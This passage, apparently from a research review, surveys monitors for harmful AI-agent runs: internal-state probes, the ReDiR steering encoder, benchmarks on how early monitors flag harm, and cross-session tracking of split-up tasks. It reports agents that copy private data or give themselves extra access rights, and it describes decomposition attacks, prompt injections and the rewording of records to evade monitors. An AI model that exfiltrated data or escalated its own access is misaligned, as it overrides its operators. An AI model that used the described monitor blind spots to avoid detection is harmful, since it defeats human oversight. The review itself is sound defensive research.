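A language model processes text layer by layer, turning it into long lists of numbers called internal states, and produces words only at the end. Jiao and Anderson asked whether the internal states of guard models contain information about harmful runs that never reaches their verdicts. These states belong to the model that reads the record, not to the agent, so a provider could use the method on agents whose workings it cannot inspect.

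Jiao and Anderson's cleanest experiment used pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final action. The only difference was that one run left out part of the description of the tool the agent called, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models' scores ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance. But a simple linear direction in the same models' internal states ranked the pairs correctly up to 94% of the time, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the same edit was made to a tool the agent never used, accuracy dropped to near chance. The models apparently represented the relation between an action and its context, not just the missing text.

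When the content was openly harmful, by contrast, the guards' ordinary scores ranked the pairs correctly more than 70% of the time. The internal direction for harmful content was also almost unrelated to the one for unsafe tool use. Learning to spot harmful language therefore does little to prepare a guard to spot an ordinary-looking action in the wrong context, which may be why guards designed for chat do badly on agents.

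Jiao and Anderson turned this into a monitor called TACIT. It passes the whole run through an unmodified language model and takes the internal states from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all of them. If x is the resulting list of numbers, the probability that the run is unsafe is

s = σ(u · x + c),

where training sets only the weights u and the constant c. With Qwen3-4B this came to 5,121 trainable numbers, about a millionth of what full fine-tuning adjusts. The best layer was the 22nd of 36. TACIT writes no text, so it needed only 40 milliseconds for a judgement, compared with 215 for one of the guards.

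Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each class, safe and unsafe, and averages the two scores. Across six benchmarks, the best existing guard had an average macro-F1 of 62.3. TACIT's simple version averaged 80.7, and a version that combined several layers averaged 86.2.

Much of that gap comes from training on the same benchmarks that supplied the test cases, an advantage the guards didn't have. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training and tested on it, the multi-layer version averaged 65.7, against 61.1 for the best guard. The simple version scored 62.6 with Qwen3-4B but only 58.3 with Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than the guard. On unfamiliar kinds of misuse, an operator will probably see results closer to these held-out figures than to the headline ones.

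TACIT also complicates the case for compression. When Hong and colleagues removed S from TRACE, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%, and they concluded that the compact representation was critical. But TACIT's simple version scored 95.0 on R-Judge with an unmodified model, a linear classifier and no Compressor. The two papers used different models, test splits and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, TRACE's accuracy may have fallen more because it was trained to rely on S than because such records need compressing.

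The matched pairs and the six benchmarks test whether a model can relate an action to its context. This ability is necessary for catching a user who spreads a plan over many requests, but probably not sufficient, and none of the tests isolates that case. TACIT also reduces an entire run to a few thousand numbers and then to a single probability, which gives a reviewer no indication of which steps produced it.

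### Feeding the evidence back to the agent

ReDiR, the system in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), uses the accumulated evidence to change what the agent does next, instead of only flagging or stopping it. ReDiR is part of the agent rather than a separate monitor, but it also has to read a whole run.

Before each action, ReDiR's encoder reads the run so far and produces eight lists of numbers, much as TRACE's Compressor produces 16. ReDiR adds these lists to the agent's input, and the agent, whose weights stay fixed, generates its next action from the run and the lists. If the run looks harmful by then, the lists should steer the agent towards ending the task. After each action, the encoder rereads the longer record from the start, so it doesn't rely on notes made before the run's purpose was clear.

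To train the encoder, Dai and colleagues first gave the agent's model a harmful task stated openly and kept the responses in which it safely ended the work. They then trained the encoder so that the same model would respond that way when the task arrived in pieces. A second training objective penalised changes in behaviour on harmless work. Responses from the agent's own model worked best as training targets. In a test on 30 harmful tasks, no attacks succeeded after training on those responses, compared with 37% after training on responses from a different model, Kimi-K2.5.

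The main test used the multi-turn benchmark MT-AgentRisk. Training used 55 file-handling tasks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 295 tasks with eight other kinds of tool.

| Agent's model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

Attacks can also fail because the agent makes a mistake, so Dai and colleagues separately counted the runs in which it deliberately stopped before the harm. With ReDiR, the agent did this in 86% to 98% of these tasks, which means mistakes explain little of the improvement. The extra reading added 0.6 to 5 seconds to each action, depending on the model, but harmful tasks still finished sooner overall because the agent stopped earlier.

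ReDiR wrongly refused none of 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE wrongly refused five. That is encouraging, but with only 50 tasks, ReDiR's true rate of wrong refusals could still be nearly 6%, which would be a serious nuisance to anyone who runs agents every day.

ReDiR did less well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, which its training did not cover. With Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the attack success rate only from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE reduced the rate to 1.2%, but the agent completed only 69.1% of its legitimate work with MAGE, compared with 88.7% with ReDiR and 83.5% with no defence. In a test on 30 tasks, ReDiR was not systematically weaker against an attacker who knew how it works, but the test covered only one agent and one line of attack.

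The approach requires control of the agent's internals, so whoever runs the model can use it, but an outside monitor can't. Its encoder also receives only the record available to the agent, so it can't piece together a series of requests if the earlier ones came in another session.

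## How accurately, and how early, do whole-run monitors raise the alarm?

Most monitors raise an alarm and leave the operator to act on it, so an accurate alarm is useful only if it comes at the right time. In the most direct test so far, the best whole-run monitors flagged more than 90% of harmful runs, but their first flag came at the right time in only about half of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early.

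### The Oxford benchmark

That test is the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, of the University of Oxford. It contains about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work.

| Kind of record | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Split-up tasks | 582 | 583 |
| Split-up tasks with unrelated harmless work mixed in | 582 | (same 583) |
| Prompt injections | 1,881 | 947 |
| Runs in which the agent refuses | none | 1,644 |

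The split-up tasks come from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm, which rewrites each harmful goal as a sequence of three to thirteen user requests, typically seven. The harmless controls are ordinary multi-step tasks with the same structure, also from DecomposedHarm. The dataset contains only the user's side, so Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and made up the tools' results. In the main set, harmful records average 30 messages and harmless ones 28, so length alone does little to distinguish them.

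The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompted designs and three set-ups of existing guard models. They repeated the core designs on other language models, ten in all. The main results use Gemma 4 as the monitor too.

### What counts as a timely flag

Pramod and colleagues locate harm in the agent's messages, because a user's request does no damage until the agent acts on it. They mark three points in each harmful run:

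- E, the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself
- O, the first message in which it commits to the user's harmful goal
- X, the first tool call at or after O, which accomplishes that goal

The harm window runs from E to X. Let t* be the first message whose suspicion score reaches the operator's threshold. The flag is early if t* < E, timely if E ≤ t* ≤ X, and late if t* > X. Recall is the sum of the early, timely and late shares, which is why a monitor can have high recall and poor timing. The aim is to choose a monitor and a threshold that

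maximise P(E ≤ t* ≤ X | harmful run), subject to P(any flag | harmless run) ≤ 0.1.

One example in the paper has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. At message 14 the agent drafts a deceptive email, but the window for a timely flag is still closed because an unsent draft harms nobody. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. At message 67 the agent commits to handing over stolen data, and it does so with a tool call at message 68. At message 71 it only reports that the work is finished. A first flag at message 1 or 14 is therefore early, one at 25 or 67 is timely, and one at 71 is late.

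A flag can count as timely and still come after serious damage. In this example, the agent has already broken into a private system by message 67, yet a flag there scores the same as one at message 25. The window for a timely flag is 44 messages wide here, compared with a median of 10 for split-up tasks.

### Results on split-up tasks

The table gives combined results for the four main designs on both sets of split-up tasks. For the "best threshold" column, the researchers chose the threshold that gave each monitor the most timely flags on the test runs within the 10% limit. An operator cannot do this, because it requires knowing which runs are harmful and where the harm begins. For the last two columns, they set the threshold beforehand, using 58 harmless runs they had put aside.

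| Monitor judges | AUC | Recall | Timely, best threshold | Timely, threshold set beforehand | Early, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| User's purpose, full history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% | 88.8% |
| Agent's action, full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 74.0% |
| Extracted quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

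Reading the whole run helps a monitor detect harm. The current-step monitor missed 22% of the harmful runs, while the other three missed 4% to 7%.

The benefit for timing is much less certain. The purpose monitor has the highest AUC and recall of the four but the worst timing. The action monitor beats the current-step monitor only at the favourable threshold. With the threshold set beforehand, it does worse, and this wasn't due to which 58 runs the researchers set aside. Over 500 random choices of those runs, timely flags averaged 36% for extracted quotations, 33% for the current step, 26% for the agent's action and under 4% for the user's purpose. A monitor without the history may have little to detect until a step looks bad by itself.

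More capable models did not solve the timing problem either. In the Qwen3.5 family, the action monitor's timely share on the main set was 47% with the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and 52% with the largest (27 billion), even at the favourable thresholds.

The 10% limit is also generous. Earlier work on monitoring untrusted agents assumed that an operator could review only 2% of runs. Pramod and colleagues applied the 2% limit to their three core designs, on split-up tasks and on injections. In five of the six combinations, the monitor could meet it only by flagging nothing.

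### Why the flags come early

The benchmark's scoring method accounts for part of the purpose monitor's low timely share. The monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request that the agent is about to carry out. The harm window opens only with the agent's reply, so the flag comes one message too early and doesn't count as timely. When the researchers counted only the scores on agent messages, the monitor's timely share rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%.

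Most of the remaining early flags seem to be reactions to preparation. The researchers examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen fell on preparatory steps such as drafting or searching, which the labelling rules deliberately exclude. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the monitor was right to flag them and the window should have started earlier. One had no apparent basis.

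A monitor that reads the full history can give a higher suspicion score after each preparatory step. If the threshold is low enough to catch most harmful runs, the score may well cross it before the agent does anything harmful. Raising the threshold delays the flag but also makes the monitor miss some harmful runs. The recall and best-threshold columns in the table can therefore come from different thresholds, so an operator may not get both figures at once.

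Many of the early flags come only a few messages before the window opens. At the favourable thresholds, opening the window four messages sooner raised the timely share of five designs by 14 to 27 percentage points. Opening it 16 messages sooner brought all five to between 70% and 86%. In every case, at most 3% of harmful runs were flagged late.

### Is an early flag a mistake?

If the user is pursuing a harmful goal, an early flag can prevent all of the harm, and few operators would object to it. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that flags on preparation count as early because of how they defined the label, and they describe the timely share as a lower bound on detection.

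But an operator doesn't know in advance which runs are harmful, and legitimate work can begin the same way. For example, a security team that trains staff to recognise fraud also drafts deceptive emails. The 10% limit protects such a team only if the harmless test runs include work like theirs, but the benchmark's harmless runs are ordinary tasks. A monitor that reacts to preparation could stay within the limit on the benchmark and still flag a much larger share of legitimate work that resembles an attack.

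In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that timely intervention matters more than early intervention. They created 512 pairs of runs to train a monitor. The runs in each pair are identical up to the decisive action, where a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient, makes one a violation and the other legitimate. Any alarm on the shared steps would also stop the legitimate run, so a monitor must wait for that action to tell them apart.

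They then tested monitors on 327 other pairs, each made up of a safe and an unsafe run of the same task. An untrained Qwen3-4B model flagged both runs in 55.0% of the pairs and judged both correctly in 36.4%. After the full training, the same model flagged both in 16.5% and judged both correctly in 75.5%. This tendency to flag safe runs therefore depends at least partly on training. The method rewards a monitor for letting the agent continue before any risk is visible, asking a question while an answer could still prevent the harm, and stopping the agent when harm is imminent.

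### Runs in which the agent refuses

Premature flags are easiest to see in runs where the agent would have stopped by itself. Pramod and colleagues ended some runs with a refusal at the first harmful point, so these runs contain suspicious requests and preparation but no harmful action. With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, monitors that judge the agent's action flagged 28% to 48% of the runs ending in refusal on most of the models tested. Monitors that judge the user's purpose flagged 82% to 99% of them on every model with a usable threshold.

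Purpose monitors flag the refusal itself, which action monitors almost never do, but by then both have often flagged the agent's preparation. The action monitor with Gemma 4 flagged 83% of runs when the agent refused later, at the point where it would have committed to the final goal, compared with 47% when it refused earlier. The additional flags were correct because they came at or after the agent's first harmful commitment.

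Jiao and Anderson had the same problem with TACIT, their monitor based on internal states. TACIT scores an unfinished run as if it had ended there, so an operator can use it while the agent is still working. In one example, a fixed threshold would have stopped the agent because of the user's request, before the agent had done anything wrong. The same evidence appears in runs that end in a refusal, which count as safe.

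A flag on a refusing run prevents no harm and takes reviewers' time away from real attacks. The 10% false-positive rate also understates what an operator would see. If 5% of an operator's harmless runs were refusals of this kind and the action monitor flagged 47% of them, its false-positive rate would rise from 10% to about 12%.

### Prompt injections

The results for the same four designs look quite different on prompt injections. The timely column again uses the most favourable threshold.

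| Monitor judges | AUC | Recall | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| User's purpose, full history | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Agent's action, full history | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extracted quotations | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The purpose monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless runs, because those runs also contain the planted instruction. A separate comparison of two prompts suggests that what the monitor judges matters more here than how capable it is. When asked for the probability that the requests and tool results were malicious, Gemma 4 had an AUC of 0.511 and Qwen3.6 had 0.617. When the prompt included the agent's messages and asked about the agent's latest action instead, the AUC rose to 0.852 for Gemma 4 and 0.987 for Qwen3.6.

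Guard models built to detect harmful content were also less accurate on injections than on split-up tasks. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.803, and Qwen3Guard's from 0.897 to 0.634. Neither model has a category for an agent that follows instructions its user never gave.

Timing an alarm is much easier with injections. The harm window is typically two messages wide and opens as soon as the agent decides to obey, which leaves little harmful preparation for a monitor to flag beforehand. On injections, the action monitor's timely share also rose with model size, from 26% with the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 94% with the largest, but the same models hardly improved on split-up tasks. A good result on injections is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will stop a decomposition attack at the right moment.

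### How far to trust the Oxford figures

Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and simulated every tool result in the split-up tasks, and it was also the monitor in the main results. Nine other monitor models showed similar patterns, which makes it less likely that Gemma 4 was just recognising its own writing. But all ten monitors read the same records, so any artefact in those records could affect every result.

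Gemma 4 was also shown the harmful goal while writing the agent's replies, so the replies could have contained hints of it. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful runs without showing it the goal. The purpose monitor's AUC over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that hints in the replies had little effect on the monitor's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out other leaks.

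The labels are a bigger concern for the timing results. Claude Opus 5 marked where harm began in each split-up task, and GPT-5.6 Sol independently marked 40 of the same runs. The two models chose the same message in 27 of the 40 (67.5%). They mostly disagreed about whether an action was harmful at all, the same judgment needed to separate preparation from harm. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful runs, and the researchers left these out of the recall and timing figures.

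The refusing runs use an older set of labels. When Claude relabelled the 548 runs they came from, it moved the first harmful point in 294 of them, typically to three messages later. Under the newer labels, many of the refusals therefore come during preparation.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how well monitors catch determined attackers. In a small trial, a model reworded stored records to make them look innocent and evaded the monitors in at most 5 of 40 cases. But the model could not change what the agent had done or respond to the monitor during a live run.

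### Do other tests find the same?

Monitors can raise the alarm promptly when harm begins at one clear step. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied programming agents that depart from their assigned task, for example by copying private data. The main test used 108 such runs and 108 matched runs in which the agent did the same job faithfully. A flag counted as timely if it came at the departure or within three steps after it. A monitor based on GPT-4.1-mini caught 95.4% of the departures and flagged 5.6% of the faithful runs, and 89% of its detections were timely.

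The same test included a monitor with 847 text-matching rules, which caught 86.1% of the departures but also flagged 77.8% of the faithful runs. Only 23% of its detections were timely, compared with 24% for flagging every run at a random step. On average, it fired five steps before anything had gone wrong. Felicia and colleagues conclude that such rules detect suspicious syntax rather than the moment when an agent goes wrong.

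These agents work normally until they do something the task never called for, so they do less beforehand that could arouse suspicion. Alarms were least timely when the departure from the task was subtle. The language-model monitor's share of timely alarms fell to 78% for data theft and 72% for agents that gave themselves extra access rights.

*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers attacks whose fragments are spread over several cooperating agents. A trained detector caught 99.5% of these attacks while flagging 1% of the runs that contained no fragment. It could detect an attack only after a fragment had appeared, and nearly all its false alarms were on runs whose fragments were never combined. The fragments were evidently recognisable individually, which is much less true of the parts of a well-split task.

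Gu and colleagues made the most recent comparison, testing 14 monitors on five existing benchmarks. They measured how often a monitor intervened by the last step at which it could still prevent the harm. Early flags received full credit.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 78.3% | 25.2% |
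| StepSafe, smaller version | 72.4% | 20.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 65.3% |

All 14 monitors raised false alarms on more than 10% of safe runs, although the researchers did not tune them to stay within that limit. Late flags were again uncommon. The main exception was Qwen3Guard, which flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time.

StepSafe's timing looks better than anything in the Oxford results for split-up tasks. Its smaller version first intervened at the last preventable step or one action before it in 59.1% of unsafe runs, and two or more actions before it in 19.5%. Some of the difference probably comes from the test material. One benchmark, R-Judge, has very short records that leave little room for an early flag. GPT-5.6 models also labelled the steps, which could favour monitors from the same family.

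In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether a monitor should interrupt an agent, when it should do so, and what the risk is. Their 1,139 runs involve careless agents, not users who split up a harmful task. The acceptable window for interrupting opens at the first visible sign of risk and closes just before the step that makes the harm irreversible. For full credit, a monitor has to stop the agent inside that window and correctly identify which of 13 kinds of risk is present.

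GPT-4o did best of the 16 models, with full credit on 40.7% of runs. On average, the models earned full credit on 28.2% of runs, stopped the agent too early on 46.6% and stopped it too late on 0.4%. The remaining quarter includes runs that a model stopped in time but misdiagnosed. These models are old, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Early stops were common even though this window opens at the first sign of risk, whereas the Oxford window opens only when the agent commits to something harmful. Every run contains a hazard, so the test can't measure how often the same models would interrupt entirely safe work.

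Sun and colleagues attribute many of the early stops to alarming words. When they replaced these words with neutral ones in every run, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early stops moved into the acceptable window but only 27 of QwQ-32B's did, although both models had originally stopped more than 60% of runs too early. The researchers conclude that QwQ-32B and other open-weight models depend more heavily on keywords. But the result is also compatible with the opposite reading, since removing the words should have corrected many of QwQ-32B's early stops if the words had caused them. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change corrected only about one in six early stops, so alarming words probably explain some of the early stops but not most.

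## How can harm be traced across one user's separate sessions?

A whole-run monitor loses the earlier evidence when a user ends one session and opens another. To follow a harmful task across sessions, a provider has to keep some information about each user between sessions, and the information it keeps determines which harmful tasks it can recognise.

### What a monitor has to remember

Spreading a task over several sessions seems to make misuse easier. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on the same split-up tasks in three forms. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts came in one prompt, 26% when the parts followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh agent. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not noticeably easier to misuse across sessions, and the tests covered only two kinds of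 harm.

Flagging a user only when a single session looks harmful misses a well-split task, because each of its sessions looks harmless. This rule also makes a false flag more likely as a user's sessions add up. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and its errors are independent, a user with 100 harmless sessions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of being flagged at least once. Real errors probably cluster on people with unusual work, so the monitor would wrongly flag fewer users, but flag them repeatedly.

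A provider could instead keep every session and reread them all whenever a new one arrives, but that quickly takes a lot of compute, so most designs keep only a selection.

| Memory | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent requests | The last few dozen requests | Everything older |
| Most suspicious requests | The requests with the highest suspicion scores | Parts that looked harmless when they arrived |
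| Capability inventory | A yes or no for each item on a list of capabilities | Anything not on the list |

Suppose requests A and B each look harmless but together are strong evidence of a plan. A user has made 400 requests, and A was the 5th and B the 380th. A memory of the last 30 requests contains B but not A. A memory of the 30 most suspicious requests contains both only if both scored highly when they arrived. If the scores are no better than random, the chance that it contains both is about 0.5%. An inventory records both, however ordinary they looked, but only if someone listed A and B beforehand.

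### Keeping the most suspicious requests

In their 2025 paper arguing for stateful monitors, Brown and colleagues also built a test for them, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Its core is 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. The researchers split these questions into parts, along with questions from an older set that leading models answer freely. They labeled each part harmful if it came from a refused question and harmless otherwise.

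Both groups of questions deal with sensitive science, so telling them apart is harder than separating dangerous requests from everyday ones. The labels also reflect each part's source rather than its content, so some "harmful" parts may be indistinguishable from harmless ones.

Llama Guard 3, a small guard model, reached an AUC of only 0.60 on the parts, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Brown and colleagues then trained it on a fifth of the examples, which gave the defender the advantage of knowing exactly what kind of attack to expect. Its AUC rose to 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

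Next they judged users instead of individual requests. A memory of recent requests worked when a large share of a user's traffic was harmful, but not when many harmless requests separated the harmful ones. So they had the trained guard model score each request and kept up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring requests in a buffer. A second model reads these together, from most to least suspicious, and classifies the user. The test histories had 10 to 400 requests each.

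With the trained guard model as the second reader, the buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Llama-3-70B did worse than the guard model on single requests but better on thirty together, which suggests that connecting requests depends more on general ability than on training to recognise suspicious wording. But the models differ in both size and training, so either could explain the result.

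The buffer depends on harmful parts looking at least somewhat more suspicious than most harmless requests. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmful part outranks a harmless one about three times in four. But to stay among the top 30 of 400 requests, it has to outrank more than nine in ten of the others.

Brown and colleagues also varied how many of a harmful user's requests were harmful. The table gives the monitor's precision when it catches 90% of the harmful cases.

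| Harmful share of requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | About 0% | 17.4% |

For single requests, precision fell almost to zero as harmful requests became rarer. It was never far above the share of requests that were harmful, which is the precision of flagging at random. Brown and colleagues emphasise that the buffer's precision fell much less, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong at every level. They acknowledge that diluting the harmful requests could still raise false alarms considerably for every classifier they tried.

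The buffer's steady results may also be partly an artefact. If the table used the same histories of at most 400 requests, then at a rate of one harmful request in 4,000, fewer than one in ten users labelled harmful had made a harmful request. A monitor could catch 90% of the users labelled harmful only by flagging nearly everyone, so its precision would be close to the share of harmful users in the sample. The bottom rows are therefore weak evidence that the buffer can find a few harmful requests in a long history.

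Both models date from 2024, and current ones are probably much better judges. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic asks Claude for a short assessment of the conversation's safety after each response. With Claude Fable 5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not accuracy on split tasks.

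### Is a selection worse than the full record?

A monitor may do better with a selection of messages than with the full record, even though the selection contains less information. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with 26 attacks and 28 harmless histories, averaging about 20 sessions each. Half of the harmless histories resembled an attack in their overall pattern, although every request was legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each session alone, the full record, or a memory of 50 high-ranking messages selected from that record. The attacks came in two versions, the second reworded so that individual sessions looked more innocent.

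| What the model read | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full record | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full record was no better than separate sessions on the reworded attacks, while the 50 messages led to more detections and fewer false alarms on lookalikes. Every record fitted easily into the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference. The harmless text around an attack apparently made it harder to recognise, which fits what Arike and colleagues found earlier, that monitors often do better with less to read.

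The memory's lead over the full record is small, though, at six attacks and four lookalikes. The selection may not account for all of it, because the model also received a different prompt with the memory. Many of the attacks, such as planted instructions and data theft through company agents, were also unlike a user collecting parts of a forbidden task. The monitor had a written policy stating what each agent was allowed to do, but a provider of a general-purpose agent has no policy that specific to compare a user's requests with.

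The test also provides little evidence that the model would have raised an alarm before the damage occurred. The model gave one verdict per history and received the 50 messages in order of rank, not in the order the user sent them.

### Building an inventory of capabilities

Isak and Dressman object to ranking requests by suspicion in the first place, because a part may become incriminating only when its complement appears months later. Their monitor, Magnet, keeps a record of what each user has obtained. They define a capability as something an interaction has produced, such as a document or working code, that a user can combine with other results into something harmful. It works in four steps:

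1. Experts take a harm and list the capabilities that it requires.
2. After each session, a language model reads the agent's outputs, but not the user's requests. It marks each capability on the list with 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not. Session j becomes a row of zeros and ones, v_j.
3. The system merges a user's rows with the logical operation OR, so that an entry in the merged row is 1 if it is 1 in any session: V = v_1 ∨ v_2 ∨ … ∨ v_n.
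4. For each harm, the system calculates what fraction of the required capabilities appear in V. It flags the user if the fraction for any harm reaches a threshold that the operator has set.

Suppose a harm requires four capabilities, A, B, C and D, and the threshold is 75%.

| | A | B | C | D | Inventory so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
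| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Merged by OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flag |

No single session produced more than half of the capabilities, but the merged row reaches the threshold after session 3. The second appearance of A adds nothing. The result would be the same if the sessions came in another order or had a thousand unrelated sessions between them. With a threshold of 50%, the flag would have come after session 2, but on weaker evidence.

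The inventory takes up very little space, and the model reads each session only once. A reviewer can also understand the reason for the flag, which is that the user has three of the four capabilities needed for a particular harm. But to check whether a 1 in the inventory is correct, the reviewer needs the session it came from.

Magnet's OR can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. This helps it catch slow attacks, but it also makes mistaken 1s permanent, which could cause trouble for heavy users. Suppose the model wrongly marks each of the four capabilities in 0.1% of harmless sessions, independently. The chance that at least three of the four entries are 1 is then about 0.3% after 100 sessions and about 53% after 1,000. Letting entries expire would reduce this problem, but it would also drop a patient attacker's earlier results from the inventory.

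### Results on 336 scenarios

On 336 scenarios, Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors. One judged each session alone. The other used a compressed history adapted from Azarafrooz's design that kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the harms. All three monitors used Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same expert-written list. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
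|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1. All the percentages fit a test set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless histories. If that was the split, judging each session separately caught 75 attacks, using the compressed history caught 121 and Magnet caught 126. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having any memory across sessions. Magnet's lead over the compressed history would be only five attacks, which could easily be due to chance.

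The high precision depends on half of the histories being harmful. On the same reading, Magnet raised six false alarms on 168 harmless histories, or 3.6%. If only one user in 1,000 were harmful, about 2% of its flags would be correct. That might be enough to choose which accounts to examine more closely, but not to ban anyone automatically.

Another experiment favours Magnet more clearly. When histories were highly repetitive, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%. Repeats can fill a memory that has a fixed number of places, but they leave an inventory unchanged. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three monitors, despite the claim in the paper's introduction that it weakened the compressed history.

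Isak and Dressman don't report after which session each flag was raised. An operator could update the inventory after every session, but the published results don't show how many capabilities an attacker would typically have by the time a flag is raised.

### Capability or stated purpose?

The case for tracking capability is that users can lie about their purpose, as some operators in the Cisco Talos logs apparently did. A false claim may persuade an agent to do the work, but it doesn't change what the user gets, and a monitor that reads only the outputs never receives the claim directly. Isak and Dressman argue that outputs and the effects of tool calls are therefore much harder to disguise than intentions.

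The comparison doesn't test this argument directly, because the monitors differed both in what they read and in how they combined it. Magnet's small advantage could come from ignoring the user's requests or from merging sessions with a logical OR. A fairer test would run Magnet twice, once with the requests and once without.

The choice of harmless histories also favoured Magnet. Some came from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the rest were failed attack attempts. These attempts counted as harmless because the user obtained too little, even though the purpose was harmful. The scoring would therefore have penalised a monitor that correctly recognised the purpose.

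More importantly, neither group represents specialists who gather the same capabilities for good reasons. A security team preparing fraud-awareness training may collect everything a fraudster would. If the team's merged row is identical to the fraudster's, Magnet must give both the same verdict at every threshold. Only purpose or authorisation would distinguish them, and the inventory deliberately leaves both out. Some legitimate biologists could be in the same position. The test therefore can't show how often Magnet would flag the legitimate users most likely to resemble an attacker.

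Isak and Dressman still recommend keeping purpose as a separate signal, which each organisation can combine with the inventory as it sees fit. That seems sensible, because a false cover story then wouldn't change the inventory, and a user with a convincing explanation could still give it. But someone would have to check the explanation, and their experiments don't include that step.

Another weakness is that every capability counts equally. In the example above, A, C and D might be things that many web developers obtain in an ordinary month, while B is rare outside attacks. A developer with A, C and D reaches 75%, but a user with A and B, who may be the greater concern, reaches only 50%. Isak and Dressman leave weighting to future work. The weights would have to come from data on how often legitimate users obtain each capability, alone and in combination.

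The list also covers only harms that experts have foreseen and broken down. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection in computer security, which recognises known threats well but new ones badly. Their test couldn't measure this limitation because both harms it covered, phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon, were known beforehand. Even for a listed harm, the inventory omits capabilities that a user already has or gets from another company's model. A threshold below 100% compensates for some of these gaps but causes more false alarms.

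### Summaries for harms nobody listed

Written summaries can keep details that don't fit a fixed list. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitored a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements, and only the overall pattern shows which.

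A model first condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, recording the user's apparent intent and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, so a model can read them together and write a report on the overall usage, typically for a single user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions. Human reviewers read the report first, and if they agree that the usage looks bad, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

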